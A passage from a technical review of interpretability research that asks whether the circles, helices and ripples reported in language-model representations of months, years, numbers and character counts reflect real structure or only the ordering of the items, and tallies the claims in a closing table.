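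The researchers tested the theory on Gemma 2 2B, an open language model from Google with about two billion weights. They gave it short prompts such as "In the year 1776" and recorded its internal state at the last token. The months again formed a circle and the years a rippled open curve. They compared these shapes with the theory by eye, and nearly any ordered set of items whose similarity fades smoothly with distance would produce similar waves. The match is therefore good evidence that similarity in the model depends on the interval between dates, but weaker evidence that word pairs are the reason.

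The departures from the predicted curves are more informative. The Wikipedia curves have kinks at the two world wars, because so many articles discuss those years that the symmetry breaks there. These distortions are local, and the broad turns of the curve still come from the order of the years. In Gemma, years such as 1735, 1835 and 1935 were unusually similar because the model processes years digit by digit, not because of anything in history. "May" sat off the circle in the word embeddings because it is also a verb. It was also off the circle in Gemma when the input was the word alone, but with the prompt "The month of the year is May" it moved towards its place in the later layers. A theory of fixed embeddings cannot explain that correction.

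### Maps and dates that a probe can read

The theory extends to places, whose similarity falls with distance in two dimensions. For the 48 contiguous US states, Karkada and colleagues calculated components from an exponential kernel of the distances between the states' centres. They chose the kernel's two parameters by eye and report that the pattern hardly depends on their values. The leading components varied slowly across the map, as did those of the word embeddings, a text embedding model and Gemma. For Gemma, they excluded the first component, which separated states with two-token names from the rest.

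These maps resemble the gradients that Novembre and Stephens found in simulated genetic data, and should be interpreted with the same caution. Gradual variation across the country shows that nearby states have similar representations, which can happen even if the model doesn't represent directions or borders.

Researchers often test for such knowledge with a linear probe, a weighted sum of a model's internal values that they fit to predict a quantity such as a date or a latitude. Karkada and colleagues explain why probes succeed on wave-like components. Adding sine waves of increasing frequency in the right proportions approximates a straight line, as in a Fourier series, and fitting the probe sets those proportions. They prove that, for a closed order, a probe using R frequencies has a squared error of at most about 0.61/R times the variance of the positions. When they fitted each probe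 to 60 of the years from 1900 to 2020 and tested it on 60 others, the fitting error fell at about the predicted rate as they added components.

A sequence with two ends, such as the years, is even easier to decode than a cycle. With σ = 2, PC1 alone would account for 97% of the variance in the year. So when a probe can read the date from an arch, we learn little more than that the years are in order.

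Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, applied this kind of control to published results. Earlier work had decoded the coordinates of 39,585 places and the years of death of 37,539 historical figures from language models. Barenholtz repeated the decoding with averaged word embeddings of the names. These embeddings explained 50–59% of the variance in coordinates and 42–57% in year of death. The language models did considerably better, but fixed embeddings of Wikipedia articles, which distinguish people and places that share a name, matched the language model Llama-2-7B on year of death.

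Most of the language models' advantage came from assigning people to the right century and places to the right country. Within a century or a country, every method ordered the items poorly. Slow waves would produce this pattern if they account for most of the variance, since they separate distant items well and close ones badly. Decoding alone is therefore weak evidence for an internal timeline or map.

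### A circle without any pairs of months

If the circle comes from pairs of months, deleting those pairs from the statistics should destroy it. Karkada and colleagues set every co-occurrence between two months to its chance value, which makes the months' part of M zero. They then computed embeddings with 1,000 dimensions for a vocabulary of 25,000 words. The months still formed a circle in the right order, and their inner products closely matched the co-occurrences that the researchers had deleted. ("May" was again left out of the PCA.)

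Other words still carry the information. "Ski" appears more often with "December" than with "August", and "beach" appears more often with "August". The embeddings of "December" and "January" must both have a large inner product with the embedding of "ski", and when there are few dimensions, this is possible only if they lie close together. In the idealised theory, embeddings with as many dimensions as words could reproduce the zeros exactly, and the circle would vanish.

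The table of months against seasonal words looks like the ecologists' table of sites against species, except that its diagonal band wraps around from December to January.

Karkada and colleagues model this by giving each word i a favourite time of year t_i and letting its probability at time t be P_i(1 + g(t − t_i)), where g is a bump with mean zero. Multiplying the probabilities of two words and averaging over the year gives

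P_ij = P_iP_j(1 + K(t_i − t_j)),

where K depends only on the words' separation in the calendar. Translation symmetry is then a consequence of the seasons, provided that all words have bumps of the same shape. The eigenvalues of the seasonal waves grow with the number of seasonal words, whereas the months contribute only 12 × 12 entries to M. With enough seasonal words, deleting those entries barely changes the leading eigenvectors.

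A smaller test using only the twelve months and ten seasonal words, again without any month pairs, also recovered the circle. The number words from "one" to "seventeen" did not recover it. The researchers had picked the seasonal words by how strongly their embeddings followed the months, so the test shows that a few such words are enough, but this selection made success more likely. The test with the full vocabulary is stronger evidence because it involved no such selection.

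The researchers edited entries of the matrix, although the paper describes the experiment as removing all sentences in which two months co-occur. Deleting those sentences would also have removed some pairings of months with seasonal words. The researchers did not retrain a language model on text without those sentences.

### Chords and stars

Storan and colleagues generalised the theory to any symmetry that leaves co-occurrence unchanged. In 371 chorales by Bach, how often two chords appear together depends largely on their musical relation and little on the key. The theory therefore predicts circles for the 24 major and minor chords. The leading one was the circle of fifths, which musicians have long used to arrange keys. The predicted positions had a cosine similarity of 0.98 with the embeddings. Chords a semitone apart lie almost opposite each other on this circle. The slowest wave along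 the keyboard did not come first, because chords that are neighbours on the keyboard rarely appear together in the chorales.

On a sphere, the waves are spherical harmonics. The three that vary most slowly place points on an ordinary globe, and the next five are the sphere's equivalent of ripples. Berdnikov and Liokumovich reported in *Sky sphere representation in language models* (2026) that when language models were prompted about closeness in the night sky, their internal representations of 188 stars and constellations formed a globe. Storan and colleagues reanalysed the data and also found the ripples, in the predicted order, in five of the seven models.

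*Sky sphere representation in language models* also looked for the globe in text. Four guides to the night sky, totaling 131,000 words, gave a rough version with a cosine similarity of 0.55, compared with 0.22 for shuffled stars. In 17 million words of Wikipedia, co-occurrence showed no relation to position in the sky. The guides are moderate evidence at best, because the researchers chose these four from 24 books because their co-occurrences correlated with the stars' positions. The models have far more accurate information about the stars' coordinates than the globe represents, so it is unclear what they would use the globe for.

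### Waves that need no word pairs

The strongest challenge to an account based only on co-occurrence comes from number embeddings. *Convergent Evolution* (Fu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) studied language models' embeddings of the numbers 0 to 999, which have strong waves with periods of 2, 5 and 10 along the number line. The researchers replaced every number in the training text with a random one, keeping only the overall frequency of each number, and trained a new model. The waves remained, even though the replacement had destroyed all co-occurrence between particular numbers and other words.

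These waves came from differences in how often numbers appear. The differences have the same periods as the waves, presumably because writers favour round numbers. Karkada and colleagues' M divides out word frequency, so their theory doesn't cover waves of this kind.

The replacement removed a more useful property, the ability of a linear probe to identify a number's last digit. The probe scored 85 on the original model, on a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect, but fell to chance after the replacement. An LSTM, a different kind of network, had even stronger waves than the transformer but also scored at chance, because other variation in its embeddings overwhelmed the waves. Word2vec scored 29, so pairwise statistics explain only part of what the transformer learned about numbers.

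Fu and colleagues ask whether the same split exists for months and days, which nobody has yet tested. Frequency alone probably doesn't produce the months' circle, because it gives each month only one number. If that number rose and fell smoothly over the year, spring and autumn months would get the same value and the circle would collapse into a line.

The theory also describes fixed embeddings, while a language model recomputes its representation of each word from the context. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) finds that the average effect of attention, the part of a transformer that passes information between tokens, correlates strongly with co-occurrence. This may link the two cases and explain why pair counts shape much larger models, but a correlation doesn't show how much of the geometry the counts account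 for. Nava and Wyart have extended the co-occurrence theory to hierarchies of concepts in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026).

### In what sense is the circle an artifact?

The text produces a real curve of years in the embeddings, but the curve reflects only their order, and its ripples can be explained without treating them as a code for time. Unlike the years, the months form a loop that closes in the full space because December and January share contexts, so the circle reflects a true fact about the calendar. Yet a model can learn that fact in the same way it learns that skiing goes with snow, without any mechanism for cycles.

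Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, give a reason why a network would keep such a circle. They trained autoencoders, which compress an input and then reconstruct it, on lists showing which of 10,000 common words appeared in a stretch of Wikipedia. When the network had 1,000 dimensions to represent the 10,000 words, its weights for the months formed a circle, and PCA of the word lists also produced one. Overlap between related words helps the reconstruction. The presence of "December" makes "Christmas" more likely, and if the network represents the two words in similar directions, "December" automatically raises its estimate for "Christmas".

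The circle depended on compression. In a test with twelve artificial features whose correlations formed a closed order, the network arranged them in a circle when it had fewer than six dimensions. With six to ten dimensions it put them in opposite pairs, and with twelve it gave each its own direction. In that last case each feature is similar only to itself, so all waves have equal variance and PCA does not favor the slow ones. Correlated data are therefore not enough to produce a circle, because something must also make words share dimensions.

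Prieto and colleagues contrast circles that come from language statistics with circles that are needed for a task. They trained one network on modular addition and another to give the relative direction of US cities, using inputs without correlations. The first network still formed circles, and the second formed a map. When they kept only the directions that encoded the numbers or the city locations, accuracy stayed at about 94% for addition and 93% for the cities. Removing only those directions reduced it to 3% and 22%. They call such features "value-coding" and those that only register that a word is present "presence-coding".

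To tell the two apart, they suggest checking whether an arrangement matches what occurs together in the data. This works when the inputs are uncorrelated, as in their two tasks. But months in ordinary text are correlated, and a model also has to answer questions such as which month comes five months after November. A circle that began as a by-product of word counts could later become part of that calculation, so finding its source in the text does not show whether the model uses it.

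## Circles, helices and ripples claimed in language models

Researchers have reported circles for weekdays, helices for numbers and rippled curves for positions in a text. All these quantities have a natural order, so we should expect slow waves among their principal components anyway. The claims differ in how much evidence they have beyond what order and smoothness could produce.

### Weekdays and months

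In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2025) searched for curved representations without choosing the concepts in advance. They used sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite a model's internal state as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Representing a circle this way takes many directions spread around it, so they grouped similar directions into clusters. For each cluster, they rebuilt the model's states using only that cluster's directions, then applied PCA to the result.

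Researchers sorted about 25,000 directions in GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, into 1,000 clusters and inspected roughly half of the clusters. In one cluster the days of the week lay on a circle, and in another the months did. Both circles appeared on PC2 and PC3, since PC1 measured how strongly the cluster was active. A similar search in Mistral 7B, a newer open model, also found circles of days and months.

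Items in a cyclic order produce such circles simply because neighbours are similar, and word co-occurrence in text is enough to make neighbouring months similar. A model can also have the circles without being able to calculate with them. GPT-2 has them, but when Engels and colleagues gave it prompts such as "Two days from Monday is", it got 8 of 49 weekday questions and 10 of 144 month questions right, while guessing would get about 7 and 12.

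They also tested whether each cluster needed two dimensions. The separability index measures how much information one coordinate in the plane gives about the other, minimized over all rotations of the axes. It is zero if the plane combines two independent properties. The weekday cluster scored 0.95 bits. On a ranking that combined this index with a second score, the clusters for days, years and months came 9th, 15th and 28th out of 1,000.

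An arch would also score high on this test, because PC2 can be an exact function of PC1. The four points on the path from A to D would score 1 bit if they were equally common. A high score therefore rules out a plane that combines two unrelated properties, but it does not distinguish a closed loop from an arch that reflects only the order of the points.

Intermediate points give better evidence that the loops close. In Mistral, the word "winter" fell between December and January. The researchers also gave the model phrases such as "very late on Sunday" and projected its states onto the plane of the unmodified weekdays. The late version of each day was shifted towards the next day, and the early version towards the day before. If the days lay on an open curve, we would not expect a late Sunday to shift towards Monday.

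### Does the model calculate on the circle?

Mistral 7B answered 31 of the 49 weekday questions and 125 of the 144 month questions correctly, and Meta's open model Llama 3 8B answered 29 and 143. Engels and colleagues then changed the starting day or month inside these models. They fitted a map from the top five principal components to a circle, moved the model's state to the point for a different day or month, and set everything outside the circle's plane to its average. In early layers, this changed the answers almost as much as replacing the entire state.

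The average positions of the seven weekdays span at most six dimensions after centring, so the fitted map, with five components, can place almost any arrangement of the days close to a circle. The researchers' second version is more convincing because it used a two-dimensional plane that the sparse autoencoder had found in layer 8 of Mistral before anyone asked an arithmetic question. Moving the state in that plane shifted the scores of the old and new answers by 2.01 on average, compared with 2.58 for the fitted circle. When the researchers reused both in layer 6, the autoencoder's plane still produced a shift of 2.32, while the fitted circle had almost no effect.

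They also moved the state to points throughout the plane, at 100 angles and at distances up to twice the circle's radius. Mistral's answer followed the angle. This shows that the model uses position around a loop to determine the day, which order and smoothness alone would not show.

Changing the answer by swapping Monday for Thursday does not show how the model gets from the starting day to the answer, because the answer would also change if the model used the circle only to recognise the day and then counted in some other way. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) concludes that Llama uses base-10 addition to reason about cyclic concepts. On such an account, a model asked which month is five months after November would add 11 + 5 = 16 and then convert 16 to April, rather than rotating the circle by five twelfths of a turn.

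Mistral's mistakes also look more like miscounting than noise in an angle. Of its 19 wrong answers about months, 17 were one month too early and one was a month too late, whereas noise in the angle should produce errors in both directions. This is weak evidence, since a rotation that always stopped slightly short would produce the same errors.

The answer also lies on a circle. In layer 29 of Mistral's 32, separate effects of the starting day and the number of days explained 70.4% of the variation in the state just before the answer. Adding the cosine and sine of the correct answer's position in the week raised this to 84.6%. But weekdays lie on a circle anyway, so the answer would lie on one however the model had calculated it. There is good evidence that the model uses a circle to represent the days going into and out of the calculation, but little evidence that the calculation happens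 on the circle.

### Years on PC3 and PC4

The third cluster in GPT-2 contained the years of the twentieth century. Engels and colleagues called this representation circular too, although the years do not form a cycle. For each cluster, they plotted the two principal components that showed a circle most clearly, which for the years were PC3 and PC4.

Order alone would produce a loop in the plane of PC3 and PC4. If PC1 again measures the cluster's activity, then PC2, PC3 and PC4 are the first three waves along the order. PC3 makes one full wave and PC4 makes one and a half. For a random walk, plotting these two waves against each other gives the outline of a fish, a loop whose two ends cross and stick out as a tail. PC2 separates 1900 from 1999, but the plot doesn't show it. The path from A to D looked nearly closed in the plot of PC3 against PC2 for the same reason.

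The researchers did not intervene on the years, and they found no such cluster when they searched Mistral. A bend that reflects only the order of the years could explain everything they report about them.

### Counting characters in a line

To predict line breaks in text with a limited line width, a language model has to track how many characters the current line already contains. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku does this. They wrapped ordinary prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters, averaged the model's internal state in layer 2 for each character count from 1 to 150, and applied PCA to the 150 averages.

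The first six components explained 95% of the variance, compared with 91% for the first six components of a long random walk. PC1 to PC3 traced a twisting curve that resembled a helix, and PC4 to PC6 traced a more complicated curve. Gurnee and colleagues also replaced the principal components with Fourier waves and found that an equal number of waves explained at most 10% less variance. Smoothness along an order would produce both the high variance in six components and the close match with Fourier waves.

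The researchers found ten sparse features for the count. These cover wider ranges towards the end of the line, so long counts are harder to tell apart than short ones. The waves should therefore stretch out towards the end, much as they do in a random walk whose steps shrink.

The same study contains a clear example of an open order that looks closed. For tokens of 1 to 14 characters, PC1 and PC2 of the embeddings formed a circular pattern, and PC3 oscillated. A token of 14 characters is not similar in length to a token of one, so the pattern makes sense as a horseshoe but not as a closed loop. The first three components held 70% of the variance, which is unremarkable for an open order, because they would hold 78% with the long-range exponential kernel described earlier (s = 2) and about 45% with the short-range one (s = 0.2).

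### Ripples as compression

Gurnee and colleagues explain the ripples as the best way to fit many distinguishable positions into few dimensions. They start with vectors for points on a circle, each similar to its neighbours and orthogonal to all the others. The similarity matrix is circulant, so its eigenvectors are sinusoids that complete a whole number of cycles around the circle, as with the months. Keeping only the leading eigenvectors gives the approximation with the least squared error for that number of dimensions.

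Cutting off the faster waves has a visible side effect. Suppose we keep the constant and the waves with one and two cycles, which takes five dimensions. If the original similarity had a very narrow peak, these waves have nearly equal eigenvalues, and the similarity of two points an angle φ apart becomes

(1 + 2cos φ + 2cos 2φ)/5.

The similarity after projection falls from 1 to zero at 72°, reaches −0.25 at about 104°, and rises to 0.2 at 180°. The original similarity was zero at all three angles. Engineers call such rebounds ringing. Gurnee and colleagues also got ringing in a simulation that had no waves built in. They placed 100 points on a six-dimensional sphere and let each attract its six nearest neighbours on either side and repel the rest.

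Plotting only a few components also discards fast waves, which could cause ringing in a projection. However, the researchers found ringing in the similarities between the average states themselves, and in those between the feature directions. In a random walk, the inner product of two centred positions only falls as the positions move apart, and does not become positive again. The ringing is therefore good evidence that the model itself stores the count in few dimensions, but not that the individual ripples mean anything.

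An older example comes from GPT-2, which has a learned vector for each token position in the whole text. Engels and colleagues credit Adam Yedidia with discovering in 2023 that these vectors form a helix, which looks like a circle from one end. Gurnee and colleagues call this finding one of the earliest observations of ringing and ripples.

Positions in a text run from start to end without looping back, and three slow waves over these positions, plotted together, also make a turning curve. A true helix would have two components with the same frequency and similar variances, plus a third that runs along its axis. If order is the only structure, PC2 and PC3 have different frequencies, and plotting them against each other gives the fish outline instead of a repeated circle. The artifact alone could therefore fit the general description of a rippled helix.

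### How the model uses the bend

To test whether Haiku uses the curve, Gurnee and colleagues removed the leading components from an early layer. The model's predictions became much worse when the next token was a line break and hardly changed otherwise. They also took a prompt whose last line had reached 42 characters and replaced only the six-dimensional part of the state with the average for other character counts. This changed whether the model started a new line.

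Both results would also occur on a curve that bends only because its points are ordered. The analysis of attention heads goes further by describing how the model uses its curves. An attention head determines which earlier tokens the model draws on by transforming their states and taking inner products. Haiku represents the current count on one curve and the width of earlier lines on another. Some heads rotate these curves so that each count lines up with a slightly larger width. The inner product is then largest when a line is almost full, whatever its width.

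The model uses the bend to do this. If both quantities lay on straight lines through the origin, their inner product would be proportional to count times width, which keeps growing and so could not peak when the two are nearly equal.

Order alone also does not guarantee that such a rotation exists. A linear map can shift a wave by a fixed amount only by mixing a sine and a cosine of the same frequency. A closed order supplies these pairs, but an open one usually has only one wave per frequency. Gurnee and colleagues found that their simulated curves do not generally allow such a shift, but Haiku's curve does. This is the strongest evidence in their study that training shaped the curve for a purpose.

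A single boundary head is not precise enough. For example, one produced similar outputs with 5 and 17 characters left. Other heads use different offsets, and the heads' combined output separates all the values the model needs. Two components capture 92% of the variance in the curve of characters remaining.

The way the model builds the count curve also explains its bend. In the first layer, several heads each write along an almost straight direction, but they respond over different parts of the line. Their sum curves because different coordinates change at different stages, as in the path from A to D. Five heads in that layer predicted the count with an R² of 0.93, and eleven heads across the first two layers reached 0.97.

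The researchers then used what they had learned about the heads to disrupt the model's line-break predictions. Some of the counting heads also attend to the characters "@@", which mark positions in records of code changes. Inserting "@@" into ordinary prose drew the heads' attention away from the previous line break and made the model worse at predicting the next one. Most of the 180 other character pairs they tried had only moderate effects. These results support their account of the counting mechanism without relying on PCA.

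The bend in the character-count curve still reflects only the order of the counts, because nothing besides the count varies along the curve. But a model can use a bend even when it doesn't represent a second variable.

### Numbers on a helix

Numbers provide a better test of periodic structure, because some of the reported waves have high frequencies. Engels and colleagues mention an earlier finding by Hanna and colleagues that GPT-2 represents the numbers from 0 to 100 in a U shape, which a plain arch can explain and which has no causal role in the model's answers.

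Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) reported in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* that three models, GPT-J 6B, Llama 3.1 8B and Pythia 6.9B, represent whole numbers on a generalised helix. The helix combines a straight line with circles with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100. Replacing parts of the models' internal states indicated that the models use the helix for addition and subtraction.

Order and smoothness account for two of these ingredients, but not for the faster waves. For the numbers 0 to 99, PC1 of a random walk is half a wave, which is close to a straight line. PC2 is one full wave, with a period of 100, and holds 15% of the variance. A wave with a period of 10 would be the twentieth component, with 0.16% of the variance, and one with a period of 5 would have only 0.04%. The alternation between even and odd numbers would have almost none.

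If these waves have much more variance than waves with nearby periods, such as 9 or 11, smoothness is not the cause. But the model still may not use them for arithmetic. In Fu and colleagues' experiment with randomly replaced numbers, the frequency of numbers in text was enough to produce waves with the same periods. The claim that models calculate with the helix therefore depends on the interventions.

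### A contest between shapes

Kumar, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds*, compared several shapes in the same three models. They gave the models addition and multiplication problems with numbers up to 99 and recorded the internal state at the equals sign, using only problems the model answered correctly. For quantities such as an operand, the sum or a carried digit, they fitted a line, a circle, a helix and three more complicated curves. The baseline was a cubic polynomial, which can bend smoothly but has no period.

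Each shape's score was its evidence, the probability of the data under that shape averaged over all ways of scaling and orienting it, which penalises needless flexibility. A ribbon, which is a helix whose radius changes steadily, scored highest in 1,208 of the 1,457 comparisons. A torus, which combines two circles with different periods, scored highest in 230, the cubic in 13, the circle in four and the simple helix in two.

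These figures don't rule out a bend due to order alone, because the cubic baseline is too weak. A cubic reproduces about 81% of the variance of a long random walk, while a ribbon that makes a single turn over the whole series reproduces about 88%, partly because it has five adjustable terms instead of three. The procedure would probably test that ribbon, since it takes its main candidate period from the strongest frequency in the data, which for a smooth open curve is one cycle over the whole range. With thousands of problems in a comparison, a ribbon could easily fit a random walk better than the cubic does.

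The torus has the same weakness. With periods of 10 and 5, it describes a closed curve like the one for the months. Kumar and colleagues also allowed twice the main period, and a torus with periods of 20 and 10 can fit an open arch over ten digits. A fairer baseline for detecting a real cycle would be the first few half waves that any smooth order produces.

Kumar and colleagues tested whether each shape belongs to the quantity under study or comes from a related one. For instance, the last digit of 23 × 17 follows from 3 × 7 = 21. They removed the directions of related quantities from the model's states and fitted the shapes again. The shapes' advantage over a cubic fit grew in only 19% of 1,330 cases. They called the shape inherited in the other 81%, which included all the shapes for answer digits and carries.

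They then removed the shape's directions, at most five, from the model's state. Accuracy fell by an average of 7.7 percentage points, compared with 12.6 when they removed all the directions carrying information about the quantity. This suggests that the directions matter, although the main control was removing random directions, which hold far less variance. Inherited shapes affected the output about as often as the others (42% and 41% of cases), so a causal effect does not show which quantity a shape represents. Only 46 of the 1,330 cases met all the study's criteria.

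### Protons and neutrons

The network in *From Neurons to Neutrons* learns an embedding for each number, as a language model does, though it is not a language model itself. It predicted properties such as binding energy from the numbers of protons and neutrons in 3,363 atomic nuclei, and its embeddings formed a helix. The paper answers the phantom-oscillation objection with the performance of a few components and the even-odd split described earlier. This leaves open whether the helix itself reflects anything more than order and smoothness.

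One of the paper's experiments suggests that much of the helix does not reflect a cycle in the data. A network trained on a standard formula for nuclear binding energy, instead of on measurements, produced a similar spiral. The formula has a term that grows with the total number of protons and neutrons, three smooth corrections, and a pairing term that depends on whether the number of each is even or odd. This even-odd alternation is the only periodic part of the formula, so a slow turn of the helix cannot come from a cycle in the data, but it could come from smooth dependence on an ordered number.

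The alternation between even and odd matches the pairing term, so it is good evidence of learned physics. The effects of changing the helix's length and radius also resemble different terms of the formula. But the researchers fitted the helix only to the part of the plot that looked most like a helix, which makes the geometric interpretation less certain.

### Smooth steering and separate features

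Two 2026 papers appear to disagree about what such curves are. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues take the smooth effect of moving along a curve as evidence that the curve is more than a geometric artifact. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* proposes that representations consist of separate features, each with its own direction, and that curves can arise simply because some features tend to be active together.

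The second paper applied a sparse autoencoder with 131,072 features to the embeddings of 366 dates from Google's model gemini-embedding-2. The researchers selected twelve features related to months and kept only their activations, which measure how strongly each feature responds to each date. PCA of the resulting 366-by-12 table produced a curve like that of the full embeddings. For 374 colours, the activations of eight features also produced a curve like that of the full embeddings. The analysis did not use the features' directions, so they could not have caused the curves.

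The researchers chose the features after looking at the data, so this is an illustration rather than a test. It does show that a circle can appear without the features having similar directions. But features for neighbouring months must still respond partly to the same dates, just as neighbouring samples along a gradient share some species. If each month feature responded only to dates in its own month, and all equally strongly, the twelve months would be the same distance apart and PCA would find no circle. The theory of separate features is therefore another way to describe the curve, but it doesn't explain why the activations overlap.

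Smooth steering doesn't favor either view, because both predict a gradual change in the output. Moving along a curve from April to May amounts to turning one feature down while turning the next one up.

The two views make different predictions about the features' directions. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* attributes similar directions mostly to small or badly tuned dictionaries, which merge features that often occur together. For features that detect the opening letters of a word, the median cosine similarity between directions fell from 0.144 to 0.008 when the dictionary grew from 32,768 to 131,072 features. Gurnee and colleagues, by contrast, found ringing between the directions of Haiku's counting features in dictionaries of several sizes, including one of ten million features.

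This favours the curve for character counts, although the comparison is imperfect because the studies used different models and opening letters do not vary along a smooth order. The second paper also suggests that Anthropic's earlier dictionaries allowed too few features to be active at once. However, neither the ringing between Haiku's average states nor the rotation in its attention heads depends on a dictionary, so a set of unrelated directions would be an incomplete description of how Haiku counts.

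Finding the same features repeatedly does not show that a representation consists of separate parts. When Engels and colleagues trained autoencoders with ten features on points spread evenly around a circle, the features' positions varied with the random starting values. But Haiku's counting features covered much the same ranges in every dictionary, and Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the start of the line anchors them. The names of the months could anchor features in the same way.

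### Sorting the claims

Most of the studies make several claims, so the table lists a curve's shape separately from the model's use of the curve when the evidence for the two differs.

| Claim | Explained by order and smoothness? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Circle of years in GPT-2 | Explained | Years are an open order, and the plot leaves out the component most likely to separate the ends |
| Helix of token positions in GPT-2 | Explained | Slow waves along an open order form a turning curve, unless two components share one frequency |
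| Circle of token lengths in Haiku | Explained | Lengths have two ends, and an open order with limited similarity gives a horseshoe |
| Smooth steering along curves such as temperature | Explained | A bend that reflects only the order would respond in the same way |
| Circles of days and months | Partly | Similar neighbours on a closed order give the circle, but Mistral's answers follow the angle |
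| Rippled curve of character counts | Partly | Order gives the slow waves, but the ringing shows that the model stores the count in few dimensions |
| Number helix | Partly | Order gives the straight line and the period of 100, but not strong waves with periods of 2, 5 and 10 |
| Ribbons and tori in arithmetic | Partly | Smooth curves can beat a cubic baseline, but removing the shapes' directions lowers accuracy |
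| Helix of proton and neutron numbers | Partly | A formula with no slow cycle gives a similar spiral, but changing its length and radius has different effects |
| Curves from separate features for dates and colours | Partly | Overlapping activations give the curve, but the overlap itself needs an explanation |
| Rotation of the count curve by Haiku's attention heads | Not explained | The heads depend on the bend, and an open order does not generally allow such a rotation |
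| Split between even and odd proton numbers | Not explained | Smoothness puts neighbouring numbers together, and the split separates them |
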